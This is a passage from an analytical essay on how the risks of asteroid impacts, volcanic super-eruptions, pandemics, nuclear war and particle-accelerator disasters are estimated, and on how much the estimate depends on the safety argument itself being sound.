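NASA's first target, known as the Spaceguard goal, was to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre by the end of 2008. An impact by an object that size could disrupt the climate worldwide. When the search was going well, NASA asked a team of specialists whether it should also look for smaller objects.

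NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) used a cost-benefit analysis. It combined the frequency of impacts by objects of each size with the damage they would do, and estimated that the risk remaining in 2008 would average about 300 casualties a year. Tsunamis accounted for 53% of this, climate disruption for 30% and direct damage on land for 17%. A search that found 90% of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres would reduce the total to under 30 casualties a year, at a cost of $236 million to $397 million.

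If each casualty is a death and preventing one is worth $7 million, avoiding 270 a year is worth about $1.9 billion a year, so the search would pay for itself within months. This somewhat overstates the case, because the team used "casualties" from tsunamis as a stand-in for property damage, and because cataloguing asteroids doesn't stop them. A search mostly shows that particular objects are not going to hit. If it finds one that is, somebody still has to deflect it or move people out of the way.

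In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020, but didn't provide the money. According to SpaceNews, the National Research Council concluded that the lack of funding made the deadline impossible to meet. SpaceNews put spending on the search at $4 million a year. The government missed the target despite a measured impact frequency, a favourable cost-benefit analysis and a legal mandate.

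The search for the largest near-Earth asteroids is nearly complete. By August 2025, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, with about 50 left to find. (The count of 874 is above Nesvorný and colleagues' estimate for the whole population, 830 ± 60, probably because it relies on cruder conversions from brightness to size.) They had found 11,373 asteroids larger than 140 metres, or 45% of the estimated total, with about 14,000 left. The European Space Agency (ESA) listed 43,112 asteroids of all sizes in mid-November 2026. It had 2,215 of these on its risk list because it could not yet completely rule out an impact.

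The 50 kilometre-sized asteroids not yet found are about 5% of the total. If they are as likely to hit the Earth as the others were, and none of the known ones is on course to do so, the yearly chance of such an impact has fallen from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 11 million. For the other hazards in this section, such as world wars, researchers can't identify individual future events and check whether they are coming.

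New telescopes should speed up the search for smaller near-Earth objects. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began its main survey around the start of July 2026, and ESA expected discoveries to grow rapidly as a result (*Newsletter July 2026*, 2026). In October, NASA was still building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed for this search (NASA, 2026).

### The DART test and asteroid 2024 YR4

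In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The impact changed the moonlet's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. The same change in speed would move a lone asteroid about 80 kilometres off course in the first year, and further after that. The Earth is 12,700 kilometres wide, so a mission like this needs years or decades of warning.

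DART showed that deflection can work on a mid-sized asteroid, but the method is hard to scale up to the extreme case. A 10-kilometre asteroid has roughly 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by only about 1/300,000 as much. No spacecraft is on standby for a mid-sized asteroid either, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that nobody currently has a way to deflect one. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that the agency had found only about 40% of the objects over 140 metres.

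The warning system had its first serious test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. By late January the chance had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the United Nations, and it did so for the first time. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives a peak of 2.8%. By 24 February the chance had fallen to 0.004% (IAWN, 2025).

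When an asteroid is going to pass fairly close to the Earth and miss, we should expect its estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. For example, astronomers might at first be able to narrow its future position only to somewhere along a line 1 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. When further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

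The asteroid 2024 YR4 was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. The response to it exposed weaknesses in the network that astronomers would also use for a much larger asteroid. Borzych (2025) reviewed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Wildfires in Los Angeles had shut down the laboratory that calculates NASA's impact odds, and for a time the work depended largely on one analyst in Idaho. Some astronomers who could have measured the asteroid's physical properties learned of it too late to get the best data.

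Engineers also found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in February 2027, but the engineer who led the analysis judged that nobody could currently prepare one that fast. The alert therefore showed, without any deaths, that a warning can come too late to prepare a spacecraft. That is about as good an opportunity to learn as any hazard offers, and governments can now decide whether to pay for a spacecraft in advance.

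### Volcanic eruptions

Volcanoes also produce events of every size, but their record has large gaps. Ice cores had long shown that an enormous eruption took place around 1257, but researchers did not identify the volcano, Samalas in Indonesia, until 2013. Geologists miss more eruptions the further back they look, because later deposits bury the evidence or the sea washes it away. A simple count would therefore make large eruptions look rarer than they are.

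Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) corrected for this in *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*. Volcanologists measure magnitude on a scale where each step means ten times as much erupted material. The team estimated that eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, the size of Tambora in 1815, happen about every 1,200 years. Super-eruptions are magnitude 8 and eject at least a trillion tonnes. The team estimated that they happen every 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000. An influential 2004 estimate was every 45,000 to 714,000 years.

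Polar ice traps sulphur from eruptions whose deposits geologists never found. More recent evidence from this ice puts the interval between magnitude 7 eruptions at about 625 years. The Swiss and British registers left out this 1-in-625 chance. In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani (2022) use it to estimate a one-in-six chance of such an eruption this century. Rougier and colleagues' figure would make the chance about one in twelve.

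It is less certain that small and extreme eruptions have the same cause. In *Frequency and magnitude of volcanic eruptions controlled by magma injection and buoyancy*, Caricchi and colleagues (2014) argue that fresh magma entering a chamber triggers most ordinary eruptions, but that in a very large chamber, the buoyancy of the magma already there can eventually break the roof. If they are right, geologists cannot reliably estimate the number of super-eruptions from the number of small ones and have to count the largest directly. They have few to count, which is why Rougier and colleagues' range is so wide.

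The world is far less prepared for large volcanic eruptions than for asteroid impacts. Cassidy and Mani say large eruptions are hundreds of times more likely this century than asteroid and comet impacts of comparable effect. Planetary defence has dedicated agencies and receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the DART asteroid-deflection test alone cost over $300 million. Cassidy and Mani found no coordinated programme for the global effects of eruptions.

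A difference in frequency between eruptions and asteroid impacts doesn't by itself justify a difference in spending. A spacecraft might stop an asteroid, but nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so a dollar spent on volcanoes may remove less of the expected loss. Governments can still limit the damage from eruptions. The US Geological Survey estimates that monitoring and evacuation saved at least 5,000 lives when Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991. Many active volcanoes still have no monitoring instruments, and installing some would be cheap.

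Evacuation protects people near the volcano, but in the extreme case most of the deaths would come from hunger elsewhere. Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two without causing a famine. The last eruption to seriously damage harvests across the world was Tambora's, before modern trade, so governments have learned very little about feeding billions of people through a year of poor harvests, although they have learned a lot about ash. Food reserves would be the more relevant precaution, and they would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

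### Natural pandemics

Epidemics have a much richer record than super-eruptions. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled outbreaks from 1600 onwards and measured each one's intensity as deaths per year as a share of world population. A single curve with a power-law tail fitted intensities spanning a factor of 10,000. The tail's exponent, in Hanson's form, is about 0.71, which is below 1, so the most intense epidemics contribute the most to the total, as with wars.

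The frequency of epidemics was much less stable than the distribution of their sizes, and the number starting each year varied ninefold over the period. As a result, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from about 0.3% to 1.9%. At the current rate, Marani and colleagues expect one about every 400 years. They add that environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases, which could triple the chance of extreme epidemics in the coming decades. Tripling it would shorten the interval to about 130 years. An analyst can therefore use historical data to estimate the distribution of epidemic sizes, but has to estimate the current frequency of epidemics separately.

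Cirillo and Taleb applied their methods for wars to disease in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020). They used 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, beginning with the plague of Athens in 429 BC. The distribution of death tolls had such a fat tail that one new pandemic could multiply the average, which makes the average nearly useless as a forecast. They got a finite expected toll only by capping deaths at the world's population. Many ancient death tolls are little better than guesses, but the tail remained fat when they varied the figures. They concluded that governments should act against an outbreak early, without waiting for a forecast of its eventual size.

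*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav et al., 2023) gives a newer estimate, based on simulating how large numbers of outbreaks would spread through today's population and travel networks. It puts the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year, or roughly even odds over 25 years. Simulations can account for air travel and vaccines, which a curve fitted to data from the seventeenth century can't, but their results depend on the modellers' assumptions about which diseases will emerge.

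None of this work supports extrapolating all the way to extinction. Duke University's announcement of Marani and colleagues' results included a calculation, not in the paper, that a pandemic capable of killing everyone was statistically likely within 12,000 years. But our species has already lasted at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to calculate that if the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes had been as high as 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting so long. They think the true figure is probably below 1 in 87,000.

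For most of human history, people lived in scattered groups, and a disease could not cross the world in a day. Humanity's long survival is therefore weaker evidence about pandemics than about asteroids or volcanoes. It is still a reason to doubt a curve that implies extinction every 12,000 years. The curve also contains no information about what happens when a disease runs out of people who are easy to reach, and extinction depends on whether it kills the rest.

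### Paying for prevention out of ordinary losses

For budgeting purposes, a government may not need to know how likely the extreme pandemic is. Shulman and Thornley make this argument in a footnote to their main calculation. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth

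$16 trillion × 0.002 = $32 billion per year.

The pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $299 billion over ten years, or just under $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley estimate from the frequency of past pandemics that a severe one has about a 1% chance of occurring each year. At that rate, the measures would have to prevent about a fifth of severe pandemics to be worth the money, which they think is easily achievable.

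The argument is appealing because it relies on few assumptions. It doesn't require estimating the chance that civilisation collapses, placing a value on future generations, or extrapolating beyond a pandemic that finance ministers remember. Any reduction in the risk of something worse is an added benefit that requires no extra spending.

Both inputs are open to question, but their errors may partly offset each other. Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total is now over 1.2 million. At their value of $7 million per death, the difference would add about $4 trillion to their $16 trillion estimate. But almost half of that estimate was a forecast of lost output over the following decade, and the economy recovered faster than forecasters had feared. If the lost output turned out to be half what they forecast, the two corrections would nearly cancel.

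The assumed frequency of these pandemics matters more. The estimate of one a century is based on one or two events. At that rate, cutting the annual chance by 0.2 percentage points requires preventing a fifth of them. If Madhav and colleagues are right that the annual chance is 2.5% to 3.3%, the same cut requires preventing only 6% to 8%. If the true rate were one in 400 years, it would require preventing four-fifths. As in their main calculation, Shulman and Thornley rely on their own judgement that the package would achieve the cut.

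The argument also justifies only measures that work against something like Covid-19, such as early detection, better masks and faster vaccines. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is meant to stop people from buying the genes of a dangerous virus, but it would do nothing about a disease that jumps from an animal to a farmer. A government that relied on this argument alone would have no reason to fund screening.

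### Engineered pathogens

The record of natural epidemics is a poor guide to engineered diseases. Natural selection favours a virus that spreads, whether or not it kills. Rabies and untreated septicaemic plague kill nearly everyone they infect, and Covid-19 reached almost every community, but no known natural disease has done both. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why an engineered one could not. Scientists already make pathogens more transmissible, more lethal or harder to treat, and laboratories have accidentally released pathogens.

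The frequency of natural outbreaks depends on contact between people and animals, while the frequency of deliberate releases depends on how many people have the skill and the wish to carry one out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass deaths with biological agents in the 1990s and failed, partly for lack of expertise. Its failure is weak evidence about a future group with better tools. An attacker could also release a disease in several cities at once, which would remove the early stage when isolating a few patients might stop it.

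Experts' estimates reflect this difference. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives the median answers.

| Before 2100 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kills at least 1 million people | 60% | 30% |
| Kills at least 1 billion people | 5% | 10% |
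| Causes human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered one was 40 times as likely to cause extinction. If they were roughly right, an analyst who extrapolated from past natural pandemics would miss nearly all of the extinction risk from disease. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it did. Shulman and Thornley multiplied these to get about a 7.6% chance of an engineered pathogen causing a fall that large, which is also high.

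These are opinions, and those in the 2008 survey came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. But the argument about the mechanism doesn't depend on their numbers. The extreme case is still connected to ordinary outbreaks, mainly because some precautions work against both. A mask can filter out different viruses, and a system that reads all the genetic material in sewage can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before. A vaccine is less dependable, since someone could design a pathogen to evade it.

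### Nuclear near misses

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. No country has used one in war since, so the evidence on nuclear war consists mostly of near misses. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false.

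To turn near misses into a yearly probability, an analyst breaks the path to war into steps. Martin Hellman, an engineer known for his work in cryptography, did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) for a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. He judged that one in three would become a real crisis, that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon 10% to 50% of the time, and that one use would lead to full-scale war 10% to 50% of the time. The lower estimate is

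0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or 0.02% a year. With 50% for both of the last steps it is 0.5%, which is 25 times as high.

Only the first number comes from counting events. There are no data for the last, because no country has ever used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that could respond with its own. Even people involved in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about the second-to-last number. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at up to one in a hundred.

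Shulman and Thornley collect several other estimates, including one that Luisa Rodriguez assembled from experts and successful forecasters. The table converts them all to the same two periods by assuming the risk is constant over time.

| Estimate | Event | Per year | Per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman | US–Russian war from a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Rodriguez | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
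| Metaculus | Thermonuclear war before 2070 | 0.26% | 23% |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.05% | 5% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.03% | 3% |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Metaculus counts a war in which two countries each detonate at least 50 sizeable weapons outside their own territory, or three countries each detonate at least 10. Such a war could be far smaller than the one Ord has in mind. Hellman covers only one route to war, so his total for all routes would be higher.

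The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to reduce the remaining uncertainty about its annual probability. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the annual probability were 0.02%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since then would be 98%. At 0.5% a year, it would be 68%. The record is consistent with both rates and only slightly favours the lower one.

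Near misses are also hard to interpret, because each one can support opposite conclusions. The 1979 alarm shows that warning systems fail, but also that officers found the mistake by checking other sensors. The number of known near misses depends on what governments have declassified. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 incidents and describes 14 routes to war, but gives no total probability because too many of the steps are unknown. That seems reasonable given the evidence. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would be reckless to assume the risk this century is under 1%, and that estimate may be precise enough for setting a budget.

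The past rate may not apply in future. Washington and Moscow learned from the Cuban missile crisis, which they survived, and set up a direct hotline in 1963. Other changes, including more nuclear states and faster missiles, have probably increased the risk. The probability of war also differs from the probability of extinction. Rodriguez expects famine after a US–Russian war to kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still in the billions. Some scientists doubt that burning cities would put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests.

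### How the four hazards compare

The scores below cover the whole range of event sizes up to the extreme case, so a hazard with many small events can still score poorly.

| Condition | Asteroids | Volcanic eruptions | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller events occur | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly near misses |
| Same process produces small and extreme events | Yes | Partly; the largest may have a different trigger | Natural: yes. Engineered: no | Partly; a false alarm could be the first step of a war |
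| Stable enough to extrapolate | Yes | Mostly, but the record has gaps | Natural: sizes yes, frequency no. Engineered: no | No |
| Society survives failures and learns | Yes | Yes for evacuation, hardly for global famine | Yes, up to the scale of Covid-19 | Only from near misses |
| Measures for small events help against large ones | Yes for detection, less for deflection | Partly; monitoring helps, evacuation doesn't prevent famine | Mostly, but less for engineered diseases | Partly; better warning systems help, deterrence may not |

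## Particle accelerators: a hazard with no smaller version

Particle accelerators are at the opposite extreme from asteroids, because the disasters people have feared from them have no smaller versions. An accelerator drives beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide so that physicists can study what comes out. Most of the concern has been about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, east of New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Before each one started, some people worried that a collision might destroy the Earth. The laboratories' reviewers concluded that there was no danger, but they had no past accidents to count, so anyone who accepts their conclusion is relying on an argument that could be wrong.

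### Vacuum decay, strange matter and black holes

Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough disturbance might then create a small bubble of lower-energy space, much as a knock can make supercooled water freeze. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Strange matter is a hypothetical material that contains strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary nuclei. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe how a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might grow. If it had a negative charge, it would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it and then attract another. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would sink to the centre of the Earth, and it might keep growing until the whole planet was a ball about 100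 metres in radius. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions that this would require: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to matter, they are negatively charged, and colliding nuclei can produce them.

In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at tiny distances for a collision at the LHC to create a microscopic black hole. Physicists expect that it would evaporate almost instantly. If it didn't, it might slowly swallow the Earth.

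Each of these processes would sustain itself once it started, so the result would be either total destruction or no damage. Dar and colleagues considered whether a strangelet might stop growing at about the mass of the Earth, and found that this would require the forces between quarks to be tuned to roughly one part in 10^49. A first accident would therefore leave nobody to learn from it.

Accelerators do have ordinary accidents. In 2008 a faulty electrical connection at the LHC damaged 53 magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. Engineers can use such failures to predict and prevent further helium leaks, but the failures provide no evidence about how quarks behave.

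### Cosmic rays as a substitute for a record

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. When one with an energy of 10^17 electronvolts hits a stationary proton, the collision is as violent as one between two protons in the LHC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in CERN's 2008 safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least this energy have struck the Earth. CERN planned about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

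The argument is especially strong for vacuum decay, because a bubble that started anywhere in a vast region of space would have reached us by now. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in that region. RHIC's planned total was about 2 × 10^11, which gives a probability of at most

2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36.

The Earth and Moon could have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if slow-moving strangelets or black holes were deadly. When a cosmic ray hits something stationary, the products carry its momentum and keep moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave their products almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break apart when it hit a nucleus, while a slow one might survive and start growing. A fast black hole without an electric charge would pass straight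 through the Earth.

Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that produce slow strangelets. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other head-on in space. Dangerous strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star formed from it, and would then destroy that star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could not be adding more than half as many again without anyone noticing. From this they calculated that each RHIC collision had less than a 10^−19 chance of producing a slow, dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the risk is below

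2 × 10^10 × 10^−19 = 2 × 10^−9 per year.

They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The physicist Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, running RHIC for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The bound also assumes that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues report that the bound fails if strangelets decay before then but live longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, which might be long enough to cause a catastrophe at RHIC. For collisions between lead nuclei at the LHC, Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller, which would raise the yearly bound to roughly one in 10,000. They suggested looking for better arguments about those collisions.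 A weak bound doesn't mean that the risk is high, since the true risk could still be zero.

The Moon's survival is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth. On the most cautious assumptions in the first version of the Brookhaven review, cosmic rays would then have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC is one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is only one, and its chance of surviving is e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's existence is therefore compatible with a one-in-10,000 risk of destroying the Earth. The first version said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers dropped the phrase, and their revised calculation reduced the one-in-10,000 figure to one in 100,000.

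### The survivorship problem

A more basic problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence is that people can only find themselves on a planet that hasn't been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, everybody alive to ask about it would be in a region that had, by luck, always escaped.

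For black holes and strangelets, astronomers can avoid this bias by looking at distant stars, because people would still be here if those stars had been destroyed. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, since we would see a distant region destroyed only at the moment the bubble reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen to a given planet less than about once in a billion years. They also took from the Brookhaven review that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator, giving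 a yearly accelerator risk below

10^−9 × 10^−3 = 10^−12.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected to both steps. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate after they form, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. This is right for asteroids or strangelets, but probably not for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it contained planets yet. Tegmark and Bostrom need the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, nature triggers these disasters only about ten times as often as an accelerator, which would weaken the bound to 10^−10. Defending 10^−12 would require showing that those assumptions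 are extraordinarily unlikely to be true.

### The layered case on black holes

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave several separate reasons to think that the LHC was safe. A black hole could threaten the Earth only if everything in the left-hand column were true.

| What would have to be true | Why it probably isn't |
| --- | --- |
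| The LHC can make black holes | This requires extra dimensions of a particular kind |
| They don't evaporate | Whatever quarks can form should be able to decay back into ordinary particles, in about 10^−27 seconds |
| They have no electric charge | Most would start out charged, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays |
| They grow quickly | With seven or more dimensions of space and time, growth would take longer than the Sun has left |
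| White dwarfs can survive them | With five or six dimensions, black holes made by cosmic rays would destroy these dense stars within thousands of years, yet many are over a billion years old |

White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole that would pass straight through the Earth, so their survival is evidence about such black holes.

A critic has to find a fault in every layer, which is much harder than finding one mistake in a single chain of reasoning. How much harder depends on whether the faults are independent. If three arguments each have an independent one-in-100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But a one-in-10,000 chance of a deeper error that undermines all three would raise the total to about one in 10,000. Giddings and Mangano's last argument relies on the observed ages of stars and well-tested physics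 of how matter flows, so it could hold even if physicists are seriously wrong about how black holes evaporate.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Argument failure is the possibility that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' calculation. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the calculation has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. That chance is more than a million times the yearly risk the calculation produced.

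To include this possibility, let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed there is a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

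P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−6.

The chance of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Checking the argument would therefore change the result more than lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion, which would make almost no difference.

Ord and colleagues think that one in 1,000 is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. A statistical model of medical journals suggests that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman. The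 RHIC safety case also had a flaw, the survivorship problem, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after the machine had been running for five years.

Next they ask what it would take for the LHC to be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the probability of catastrophe must be no more than

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−7.

Suppose the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw must then be below

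1.5 × 10^−7 ÷ 10^−4 = 0.15%.

Ord and colleagues call it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it. They wanted a wider range of experts to examine the question before the LHC went ahead.

Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts the smaller, more common versions of a disaster. Astronomers can do this with small asteroids by comparing telescope surveys with fireball records. According to the accelerator safety argument, there should be no disasters of any size, but people would also see none if the argument were wrong and the catastrophe hadn't happened yet.

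Physicists can test some steps in the safety argument. Measurements at RHIC show that its collisions behave like a heat bath at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet in these conditions to making an ice cube in a furnace. They add that strangelets should be even less likely at the LHC, where the matter is at least as hot and contains a lower density of the particles needed to build them. Other researchers can repeat the calculations. A "red team" can also try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

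### Does the formula condemn everything new?

If a small chance of error in a safety argument is enough to stop an accelerator, it seems enough to stop everything. Even the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the expected losses cancel. Accelerators are different because physicists can describe a mechanism by which they could cause such a disaster.

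This works for pencils, but other cases are harder. A critic could ask a chemist who has made a new crystal to rule out something like ice-nine, the fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Somebody has to decide whether the proposed mechanism is plausible before applying the formula, and that decision relies on the same kind of scientific judgement that the formula gives us reason to doubt.

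Another objection is that Ord and colleagues' own argument might be wrong. They accept this, but show that it makes surprisingly little difference. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is

(0.9 × 10^−9) + (0.1 × 10^−6) ≈ 10^−7,

still a hundred times the report's figure.

The physicists' best reply concerns P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Jaffe and colleagues say that the assumptions critics use to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds don't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. All four conditions on their list would still have to hold for a disaster to happen. They think it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics won't break down in bizarre ways when an experiment goes only slightly beyond familiar territory. They also warn that no limit can be placed on the risk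 if critics may make arbitrarily bad assumptions about physics.

Suppose that the safety argument is flawed and that, in that case, each of the four conditions has a one-in-ten chance of being true. If the conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. If each has a one-in-100 chance instead, the chance of disaster is one in 100 million. The table shows how much this difference matters, again assuming 6.5 billion people.

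| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.065 |

"Flawed" also has to mean the same thing in both columns. Retraction rates and arithmetic slips include many mistakes that don't affect a paper's conclusion. Kent's own article overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and the error stayed in the published version until 2015, but correcting it changed nothing important. Anyone who counts slips like this as flaws should use a very low chance of disaster given a flaw. The chance of a flaw should be lower if only mistakes that would remove the whole case for safety are counted.

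If the safety argument for the LHC is flawed, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster looks too high, because several unlikely things would still have to go wrong. A chance of 1 in 100 million is hard to defend, because it treats those conditions as independent when a single mistake about how quarks behave could make several of them true at once. The formula can't settle where the probability lies between these figures, but it does show that the debate should focus on this probability.

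### How small a risk is acceptable?

Kent complains that scientists had hardly ever asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment should go ahead. One exception was Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up. In a world of 8 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

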